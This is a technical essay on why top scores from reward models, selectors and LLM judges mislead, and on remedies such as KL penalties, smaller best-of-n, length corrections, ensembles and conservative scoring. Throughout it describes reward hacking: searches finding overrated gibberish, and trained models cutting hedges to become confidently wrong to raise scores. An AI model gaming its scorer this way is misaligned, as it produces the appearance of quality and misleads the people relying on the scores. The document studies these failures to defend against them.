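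The wider spread causes nearly all of this. If version 2 had the higher average but the same spread as version 1, its expected top score would be 3.7, slightly below version 1's. If it had the same average but twice the spread, its expected top score would be 6.5. A developer who checks only the average score can therefore miss the change that determines the argmax.

The winning text may still be good. It is the best of 1,000 candidates instead of 10,000, which lowers its expected quality by about 0.6 standard deviations if both versions rank texts accurately. Conclusions about style can be much less accurate. Suppose the length limit was 300 words while version 1 was in use and 50 words while version 2 was. The first 48 texts in the ranking would all be short, even if neither version gave length any weight. If the limit had instead risen from 50 words to 300, the same ranking could suggest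 a preference for long text.

One way to make the scores comparable is to subtract each version's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. Version 1's best text then scores 3.8, and version 2's scores 3.2. But this assumes that the candidates from the two periods were equally good and equally varied. If a better generator was introduced at the same time as version 2, part of version 2's higher average came from better texts, and the adjustment removes that part too.

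### Frank's changing selector

The scorer for Frank, the Tumblr bot, kept changing because every new base model required a new selector. nostalgebraist used the two largest GPT-2 models, then at least two others, then Llama 1 13B. The repository *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-2_7b*, which nostalgebraist uploaded in May 2021, holds a model of the GPT-Neo type, and *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-6_1b* holds a larger one, judging by its name.

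The selector's design may also have changed. In 2020 it had two extra transformer blocks, which took input from layers 8 and 24 of the generator's 42 layers. In 2025, nostalgebraist remembered a single block that took input from one layer. Either the design later became simpler or the recollection is inexact. Even with the same design, selectors fitted to the activations of different models would not necessarily produce scores on the same scale.

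A selector can also change while the generator stays the same. The larger model's repository stores the classifiers, which nostalgebraist calls "heads", in a separate file from the language model. Its latest update changed the heads but not the language model. The update note mentions only a captioner, so the engagement selector may not have changed.

The target also moved with the rolling mean. If a better base model raised a typical post's engagement, a text that was just as appealing as before would fall relative to the average, and an accurate selector should give it a lower score. Sorting all of Frank's candidates by their stored scores would therefore mix scores from several selectors and several definitions of success.

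### Two versions of a Skywork reward model

Christian and colleagues searched ten reward models, including two successive versions from one developer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and its v0.2. Both are built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and both ranked in the top five on RewardBench. For one-token answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, the original's scores average −30.4 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and v0.2's average −9.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0.

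The average token in this test is a word fragment or a piece of code. On the original version's scale, the score v0.2 gives such a token would be 6.1 standard deviations above average. In a log that mixed the two versions, v0.2's scores for junk would outrank almost all of the original's scores for sensible words. v0.2 would take the top places despite its narrower spread, because its average is so much higher.

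The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the difference in level doesn't make either version faulty, but the difference in spread matters. If both versions follow that formula, a lead of one standard deviation means that 97% of raters would choose the higher-scoring answer according to the original, but only 73% according to v0.2. A developer could check these percentages against real choices.

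Shifting and stretching one version's scale would not make the two versions agree completely. Among the Wikipedia items, the original ranked "Imagination" first, and Christian and colleagues list no other model that did. Across all ten reward models, average scores range from −30.4 to 16.6, and standard deviations range from less than 0.04 to 3.5.

### The constant that training leaves open

Even with a single version, a reward model's scores for different prompts need not share a scale. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Adding c(x) to the scores of two answers, A and B, leaves their difference unchanged:

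[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Bradley–Terry training on pairs of answers to the same prompt x uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves the model's predictions and training loss unchanged.

Suppose a reward model gives three jokes about cats the scores 5, 4 and 3, and three explanations of a tax rule 2, 1 and 0, so a joke has the highest score. Another reward model gives the jokes the same scores but the explanations 6, 5 and 4, so an explanation has the highest score. If the training data only compares jokes with jokes and explanations with explanations, both models fit it equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind could never determine which model is right.

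When the items to rank form a fixed list, statisticians remove the free constant by adding a condition. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero. One condition is enough because any item can be compared with any other. When people compare answers only within a prompt, each prompt has its own free constant and would need its own condition.

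In practice, a reward model returns definite scores for every prompt because it uses the same weights for all of them. The resulting constants may be sensible, but the training labels provide no check on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a further calibration step for converting such scores into probabilities.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the scores. The short answers that scored 9.0 and 9.4 with the small Gemma model answered the question about the "greatest" thing ever. When Christian and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best", the top scores their searches found were only 8.2 and 8.3, though the searches may have missed higher-scoring answers. If a log contained both prompts, answers to the "greatest" question could rank highest because of that one adjective.

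*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. It argues for such comparisons because the answers differ more in quality on average and people can order them more reliably. These comparisons would also fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. But people would partly be judging the prompts. For example, someone may choose a decent joke over an excellent tax explanation because they prefer jokes.

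A selector that learns from yes-or-no labels doesn't have this free constant, because each label belongs to one text. Its scores can be compared across prompts as predictions of popularity, but they include the popularity of the topic. A mediocre post about a popular television series may have a better chance of success than an excellent post about plumbing. The top-scoring text in such a log therefore partly reflects which topics readers like.

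*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) addresses a similar problem with the time people take to choose between two texts. A quick choice tends to indicate a strong preference, but some people choose quickly whatever their preference. The method therefore ranks response times only within groups, such as the choices of one person. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83% as much data. Comparing candidates only within a prompt similarly removes the part of the score that is due to the prompt.

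### What happens when a judge changes

More evidence on versions comes from language models prompted to act as judges. These judges write a score instead of computing one from a trained output layer, so the results apply to selectors only by analogy.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, along with 1,400 essays in English. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer version, and the average score differed within every pair, by up to 133 points. Switching versions could therefore make students' writing appear 133 points worse when it had not changed. The comparison covers one hosting platform, and part of each shift may come from the software that runs the model.

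The judges' severity also differed by as much as 219 points, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so two judges can correlate equally well with human scores and still give the same essay very different marks.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as many developers assume. They had three pairs of open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, drawn from conference submissions. The table shows the results for 220 to 300 proposals. A positive shift means the newer judge was more lenient, and τ is Kendall's measure of how well two rankings agree.

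| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | τ between old and new ranking | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Only Gemma became stricter, and that shift could be chance. The turnover at the top matters more for a log. Picking a new top 30% at random would replace 70% of the old one, and changing the Mistral judge replaced almost as much. Some turnover would occur even without a new version, because these judges' output is partly random, but repeated gradings agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 to 0.93.

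The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written reasons were specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. It could therefore assess the proposals, but it failed to turn its assessments into scores that distinguished them. The same model didn't have this problem with code reviews, where its scores still separated good from bad.

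Zhang and Yang describe a version v as a function that combines several assessments of a text x into one score:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments, such as soundness and novelty, w_v gives the weight of each, b_v is an offset, and g_v is an increasing function. If only b_v changes, the order of the texts stays the same, and a formula can convert old scores to new ones. If g_v becomes nearly flat, almost every text gets the same score, and the new version is useless for ranking.

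If the weights w_v change, no formula can convert old scores into new ones. Suppose one text has assessments of 3 for humour and 1 for clarity, and another has 1 and 3. With equal weights of 1, both score 4. If the new version doubles the weight on humour, they score 7 and 5. A formula that uses only the old score of 4 returns the same number for both. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, the best single conversion removed less than 8% of the disagreement between versions about individual proposals. Zhang and Yang also gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, to test whether the newer one had more information, and this narrowed the gap by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

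A judge's version includes its instructions as well as its model. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades, creates drift either by substituting a smaller model or by keeping the model and telling it to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Rewording the instructions can change the scores even if the meaning stays the same. A paraphrased prompt raised the standard deviation of the newer Mistral model's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but left its predecessor's unchanged. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the order of the judges from strict to lenient barely changed in Portuguese (τ = 0.89) but changed considerably in English (τ = 0.56).

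### When the stored number misrepresents the score

A log may keep probabilities instead of logits. Logits of 7 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.999994, and a log that keeps two decimals stores both as 1.00. The number format can have the same effect. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so every logit above roughly 6.2 becomes a probability of exactly 1. If a thousand texts tie at 1, the sorting program breaks the tie by something irrelevant, such as the date, and the text listed first may just be the oldest.

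Logits distinguish most of these texts, but not all. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so that is the smallest lead a top score in this range can have. Christian and colleagues list scores for single tokens with their small Gemma model, and all those above 4 are multiples of 1/32, with several ties.

The scorer may also have received only part of the text. If it processes only the first 512 tokens, a 2,000-token post that starts well and then gets much worse is scored on its opening alone. A later version that processes 2,048 tokens would cover the whole post and might score it much lower, while short posts would keep roughly the same scores. In Gwern's music experiment, the code cut or padded every sample to a fixed length, so a score could be for part of a tune or for a tune followed by filler.

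Other errors come from rules outside the model. Gwern used OpenAI's published code, which gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop. This rule makes sense for English prose, where a missing full stop suggests an unfinished sentence. But folk tunes written as text don't need full stops, so every music sample scored −1. Policy training can't learn from samples that all score −1, because none is above average.

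The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scorer's scale. The small Gemma model's scores for single tokens average −5.3, so a score of −1 is well above average. For the original Skywork model, −1 would be 8.5 standard deviations above average. A developer who changed the scorer but kept the same penalty could turn that penalty into the highest score in the log.

Texts in the log can also become training data for a later scorer. Gwern, for example, used ratings of earlier samples to train later reward models. Similarly, a selector that learns from engagement can learn only from published posts. Suppose two posts of equal merit both start with a logit of 1, and the developer publishes one, which becomes a hit. After retraining on that result, the scorer may give the published post a 3 and leave the other at 1. If the published post had flopped, its score might have dropped to −1. These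 scores partly reflect what happened to the post, so they are poor evidence of which texts the scorer would rate higher without having trained on them.

### Rescoring the log

Regrading every text with one scorer reduces most of these problems. At a thousand texts a second, regrading a log of a million takes about 17 minutes. A scorer like Frank's needs its own base model, so the developer has to keep both. Together they take up about 17 gigabytes in the larger of the two Frank repositories.

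1. Choose one scorer version and freeze it, along with its instructions, its input length and any outside rules. Test it before relying on it. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 gradings, which first looks for scores that have collapsed onto one value, then for changes of order beyond the judge's own random variation, and only then for a shift in level.
2. Score every candidate together with its original prompt. Switch off rules that don't suit the text, store logits at full precision, and mark every text that was too long for the scorer to read in full.
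3. Compare each candidate with others for the same prompt, using its rank or its lead over the prompt's average.
4. Within prompts, compare texts of similar length. To see whether the scorer favours a length, compare the averages and both extremes, using equally large samples from each length band.
5. Grade the leading texts with a separate scorer, preferably one with different training data and a different base model. Because this scorer had no part in choosing them, its own random errors did not help them to the top.
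6. Read the winners, mixed with randomly chosen candidates for the same prompts and without their scores.

A developer sometimes needs the old version, for example to find out why it selected a particular post, but that version may no longer exist. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew one of the models between the Portuguese and English essays, and all 12 of the study's routine test requests to it then failed. A developer who keeps a fixed set of texts and grades it with every version can approximately convert scores between versions. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts, while the smallest shift required about 100. Converting scores with such a set reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points, but it did not remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

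Rescoring doesn't remove the optimiser's curse or the constants c(x), and because of those constants step 3 compares scores only within a prompt. It also means that texts from every period are scored by one period's taste, so a joke about the news of 2020 may score poorly with a selector trained on posts from 2023. If the frozen version was trained on posts in the log, it will still favour the published hits, and a fair comparison must then use only texts it wasn't trained on.

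Rescoring with a frozen scorer also does not add texts longer than the generators were allowed to write. The scorer's errors on unusual text remain, although they now affect every entry in the same way.

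## How to search hard without ending in degenerate text

Regrading a log with one frozen scorer makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't make them accurate. A harder search will still find whatever that scorer overrates most. Developers can limit the search, or they can change the scorer so that bad text no longer scores highest.

### Staying near ordinary text

A common way to hold a search back is to charge it for leaving ordinary text. The search then maximises

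(average score under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of one nat of divergence, in points of score. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the score of text y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π and the second is never positive, so no policy can beat π*.

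In a small example, a generator can write only three posts. It writes an ordinary post, which scores 1, 90% of the time and a good post, which scores 3, 10% of the time. Both scores equal the posts' quality. Once in a million attempts, it writes gibberish, which scores 10 but has a quality of 0.

| Policy | Ordinary post | Good post | Gibberish | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.20 |
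| β = 2 | 77% | 23% | 0.008% | 1.46 |
| β = 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.5% | 1.89 |
| β = 0.5 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 0.24 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 helps, but at 0.5 the gibberish becomes more likely than the good post. It starts out 100,000 times (11.5 nats) less likely, but it scores 7 points higher. Those points add 7/β nats, which exceeds 11.5 once β drops below about 0.61. If the gibberish scored 20 instead of 10, it would already have 99% of the probability at β = 1. A safe β therefore depends on the size of the scorer's worst errors, which developers usually don't know.

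The right β also depends on the scorer's scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The scores of the two Skywork versions had standard deviations of 3.5 and 1.0 on one-word answers, so a β tuned for one would be badly wrong for the other. Adding a constant that depends only on the prompt has no effect, because it cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1.

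The penalty is less effective against short degenerate text than against long degenerate text. A policy that always writes the same text has a divergence of −ln π₀(text), which grows with length. At 2 nats per token, the divergence is 8 nats for a policy that always writes one four-token phrase and 400 nats for one that always writes one 200-token post. With β = 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in their training runs, the penalty is 8 points for the post but only 0.16 points for the phrase, which a modest scoring error is enough to outweigh.

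Kwa and colleagues proved that when a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. If a one-in-a-billion text scores 1,000, writing it 1% of the time raises the average by 10 points and adds only 0.15 nats of divergence. Gao and colleagues found that even with milder errors, stopping training early worked as well as penalizing divergence.

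### Selecting less strictly

In best-of-n, the simplest restraint is a small n. Take a scorer that ranks the lower 95% of the generator's texts perfectly but puts worthless text in the top 5%. If a text's quality equals its percentile, from 0 to 0.95, and is 0 in the top 5%, the winner's expected quality is

n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1)

This is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 with four candidates, and falls to 0.32 with 20 and 0.006 with 100. So a scorer that judges 95% of texts correctly can be useless for choosing among 100.

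Another option, which Taylor (2016) analysed in *Quantilizers*, is to pick at random among the top-scoring texts. If the choice is uniform over the top 1% of the generator's output, no text becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, however high it scores. In the earlier example of rare, enormous errors, the best of 10,000 texts had a quality of practically 0. A random pick from the top 1% has an expected quality of about 2.4, because the wildly overrated texts make up only a tenth of that group.

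Picking at random from the top-scoring texts lowers expected quality when the scorer's errors are mild. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, the highest-scoring of 10,000 texts has an expected quality of 2.72, compared with 1.88 for a random pick from the top 1%. For someone studying a log, though, reading twenty random texts from the top 1% takes little more effort than reading only the top one, and a single error is much less likely to mislead them.

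Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how best-of-n fails as n grows. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error over the generator's texts for one prompt. Best-of-n makes no text more than n times as likely as the generator does, so the average squared error of the texts it selects is at most n·ε², and their average error is at most ε√n. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.2 for 16 candidates and 1 for 400, where it no longer guarantees anything. If n is small, however, the pool may contain no good text, and n is the only setting best-of-n has for balancing these two risks.

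Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the number of candidates only for computation and controls caution with a separate setting. It multiplies each text's original probability by

max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is whatever threshold makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Texts that score below λ drop out. Above λ, a text's weight grows in proportion to its lead, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the three-post example with β = 0.1, λ is about 2, the good post gets 99.99% of the probability and the gibberish 0.008%. The method can still fail if β is far too low. At β = 0.00001, the gibberish gets 70%.

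The linear weights also save computation. Sampling exactly from the KL-regularised policy by accepting or rejecting candidates may take around exp(R/β) of them, where R is the range of the scores. For a range of 10 points, that is 22,000 candidates at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.5. InferenceTimePessimism needs only around R/β candidates, times a logarithmic factor.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on answers that Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, wrote to three sets of questions. They used four reward models and up to 8,192 answers per question. The method's average accuracy was higher than best-of-n's in 8 of the 12 combinations of reward model and question set, but many of the differences could be due to chance. It helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on school mathematics, where it raised accuracy by 0.9% while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest reward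 model on the same questions, best-of-n was slightly ahead, at 13.1% against 12.4%. The researchers chose the best β for each combination but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which favours their method.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep the familiar methods and tune how strongly they favour high scores. One method, soft best-of-n, draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Another, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates. With scores converted to percentiles, its results come within 0.007 nats of the KL-regularised policy with the same average score, without the enormous number of candidates that exact sampling can require.

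They also prove that, under certain conditions, average quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that point. It needs a sample of texts that have both the scorer's ratings and trustworthy ratings, which could come from people or a much more expensive model.

To test this, Khalaf and colleagues altered the scores of 60,000 answers to one prompt so that the scorer was wrong only about the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-tuned soft choice gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small scorers on labels from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning λ kept the answers at peak quality in cases where plain best-of-n passed the peak and got worse. For scorers that disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best λ was 0, which ignores the scorer. A setting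 tuned for average performance across prompts can still be too strict for some of them, and Huang and colleagues warn that finding the limit for each prompt may be impossible.

### Fixing or penalising length

If the scorer is known to prefer short or long text, a developer can compare only texts of similar length, as in the procedure for rescoring a log. A search can likewise run separately at 50, 100 and 200 tokens. This prevents the scorer from rewarding length, but the winner at each length may still be degenerate. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, warns that a model rewarded for hitting an exact length can pad its output with repetition. The report recommends an upper limit instead, with credit for brevity only if the result is good.

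A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used one to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average answer had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The optimiser worked correctly, raising the average reward (accuracy minus a length penalty) from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 after it. Each token reduced the reward as much as losing half a percentage point of accuracy, so dropping 49 tokens raised the reward by more than losing 18 points of accuracy lowered it.

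*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse collapse in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. Correct answers received a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In some runs, a second term with a weight of 0.01 to 0.10 made the reward for wrong answers depend on length. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after 1,200 steps.

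| Weight of the length term for wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues mainly attribute the collapse to the length term applied to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. But one of the two runs without this term collapsed too. The formula printed for the runs with the term also penalizes short wrong answers most, the opposite of what the derivation assumes. Every run included a brevity bonus for correct answers, which could have caused the collapse in the same way, since rewards within a group of correct answers differ only by that bonus.

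Several methods therefore weaken the penalty when it starts to do harm. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Yuan and colleagues' Short-RL penalises only correct answers or switches the penalty off when accuracy drops. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty to the model's current accuracy, and reports answers less than half as long, with comparable accuracy and no collapse. Lee and colleagues combine a bonus given only to correct answers, a length target based on recent correct answers, and a weight that falls when accuracy falls. Their method cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% at about the original accuracy.

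All these methods can check whether an answer is right. A developer who trains against a selector for blog posts has only the selector's score, so an adaptive penalty would need a separate measure of quality, such as regular human ratings. There is also no standard setting for the penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested three models in two fields and found that accuracy rose and then fell with length, and that the best penalty differed between models and methods.

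### Correcting the scorer for length

Developers can also remove a length bias from the scorer itself. Fein and colleagues do this with the activations from which a reward model computes its score. They average the activations for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a text's activation vector, the correction replaces h with

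h − (p · h) p

The corrected vector has no component along p, so that direction no longer affects the score. The correction closed much of the score gap between concise and verbose correct answers, both in the older model that favoured length and in the newer ones that penalised it, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method needs few labelled examples, but it requires access to the scorer's internals. It also works only when a single direction captures most of the bias, and it did not work well on flattery, for example.

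*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares three corrections. The first subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the second subtracts the estimated effect of length, as in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The third, developed by Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida in this paper, finds neurons whose activity tracks length, bold type or other surface features, and fixes them at their median values. They applied each correction to FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and also used the reward model's choices to train a Llama model.

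| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | Trained model's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Penalty per character | 93.5% | 85.1% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Estimated length effect | 93.5% | 86.0% | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% |

The two length corrections helped when short answers were better and hurt when long ones were. This trade-off was clearer on a harder benchmark, where subtracting the estimated length effect raised accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the plainer answer was right but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where the more elaborate answer was right. Total accuracy did not change. On FsfairX, Shinoda and colleagues' own method avoided the loss on long answers, but mainly because it changed so little. It gained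 only 0.1 percentage points on short ones.

### When the search moves to another bias

Even after a correction removes the flaw it targets, the search can exploit a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. It also raised the model's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

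Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy on the factual questions, so the penalty caused both shifts. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Cutting doubts and qualifications shortens the answer, which reduces the penalty, and it also raises the reward model's score, because reward models already rate such text lower. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, so some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to confidence.

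The usual tests wouldn't have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed collection of texts can always tell a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if we know the true quality of every text. The outcome depends on the texts the search produces after the correction. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out that the problem had moved.

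They also retested the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a selector chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, the length bias was stronger than before.

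Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected scorer in best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different generators. They also recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results, as well as quality. For a selector of posts, it would make sense to measure repetition and formatting too. Even then, the search may find a bias that nobody thought to measure.

### Using several scorers

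If a text gets its high score from one scorer's accidental error, other scorers will probably disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The models performed similarly on familiar text but gave very different scores to the output of a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles, which combine several scorers, reduced undeserved high scores but didn't eliminate them, because all the scorers shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when the scorers also differed in their original language-model training, not just in the final training on preferences.

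Errors that scorers share limit the benefit of averaging them. In the earlier model, quality and error have equal variance. If half of the error's variance is common to all scorers and half is independent, averaging five scorers raises the expected quality of the best of 10,000 texts from 2.72 to 3.04, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 3.14. A scorer without errors would reach 3.85. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few scorers, and each one adds another pass over every candidate.

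Averaging several scorers also gives little protection when one of them makes an enormous error. If three scorers give a piece of gibberish 40, −5 and −4, its average is 10.3, which is higher than the average of 8 for a good post scored 8, 7 and 9. Taking the minimum puts the good post ahead, 7 to −5. This rule is more cautious, but one mistakenly low score can rule out a good text. Both rules require the scores to be on a common scale, for example as ranks among the candidates for one prompt.

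In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models still share errors. All five models they tested, from three developers, gave a higher score to a wrong answer stated flatly than to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Averaging the five scores or taking the minimum would not remove that bias. They note that ensembles moderate scores in general but cannot selectively remove one bias.

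### Retraining on what the search finds

A search that exposes a scorer's faults also supplies examples for fixing them. Gwern deliberately let the music policy drift far from the original to collect such examples and retrained the scorer on them, but the next search mostly found slight variants of the same examples.

A bad ten-token phrase with 20 workable substitutes at each position has about 10 trillion versions, so labelling a few dozen of them helps only if the scorer learns what they have in common. Zhao and colleagues' judge did learn the shared fault in 20,000 truncated answers, but that fault was easy to describe and the answers needed no human labels.

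*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) automates the search for bad examples. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write text that the target reward model scores highly even though the text is poor and unlike the training data. The method found such text even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding these examples to the reward model's training data made later policy training more stable and the resulting policies less prone to exploit its flaws.

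This remedy directly addresses the gaps in the training data, but only where the search has looked and where something can recognise the result as bad. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but catching a confident, fluent and false answer takes much more work. Each round also produces a new version of the scorer, so the developer has to rescore the log.

### Scoring unfamiliar text conservatively

Engineers face the same problem in offline model-based optimisation, where they search for a better protein, material or robot design using only a fixed set of past measurements. They fit a model to the measurements to predict how good a new design will be, and an unrestrained search ends at designs whose quality the model overestimates.

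Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. During training, a search repeatedly starts from known designs and follows the gradient to higher predictions. Training then lowers the model's predictions for the designs the search finds and raises them for the known designs, while still fitting the measurements. Unlike adversarial retraining, this method needs no labels for the new designs.

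If the model could set each prediction separately, minimising this loss with a squared-error term would give

conservative score = ordinary estimate − α · (m/d − 1)

where m is how common a design is among the search's finds, d is how common it is in the data, and α sets the degree of caution. With α = 0.5, a design that is equally common in both keeps its score, and one that is ten times as common among the finds loses 4.5 points. A real network can't set its predictions separately, so lowering one design's score also affects similar ones.

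A developer could train a selector this way on posts with known engagement. However, the method lowers the score of all unfamiliar text, including text that is unfamiliar because it is better than anything in the data. This may matter little to someone who wants a dependable post, but it defeats the purpose of searching for a masterpiece.

A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a multiple of each score's estimated error, such as the standard deviation across several scorers. In the earlier log of short and long texts, the top short text scored 8.2 with an error of 2, and the top long text, which was better, scored 4.1 with an error of 0.5. Subtracting two errors gives 4.2 and 3.1, so the short text still ranks higher. Subtracting three gives 2.2 and 2.6, which puts the long text ahead. The shrinkage described earlier would select the long text without tuning this multiple, but it needs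 a good estimate of how much quality varies.

The table sets the remedies against the four causes of misleading top scores.

| Remedy | How the scorer combines evidence | Luck in picking a maximum | Different versions and prompts | Gaps in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits the effect, less so for short text | Limits it | Cancels constants that depend only on the prompt | Helps unless errors are very large |
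| Small n, or random choice from the top | Limits the effect | Reduces it, at some cost in quality | No help | Limits how often errors win |
| Length penalty or correction | Can offset a length bias, not a taste for repetition | No help | No help | Helps with length only, and may expose another bias |
| Several scorers | Helps only if their designs differ | Reduces errors they don't share | No help until the scales match | Helps where their errors differ |
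| Retraining on the search's finds | Helps if the design can learn the difference | Little help | Creates another version | Repairs faults that the search finds |
| Conservative scoring | Lowers extreme text that is rare in the data | Helps if it reflects the size of each error | No help | Helps, but also marks down good unfamiliar text |
| Rescoring with one version | No help | No help | Removes version differences, not prompt constants | No help |
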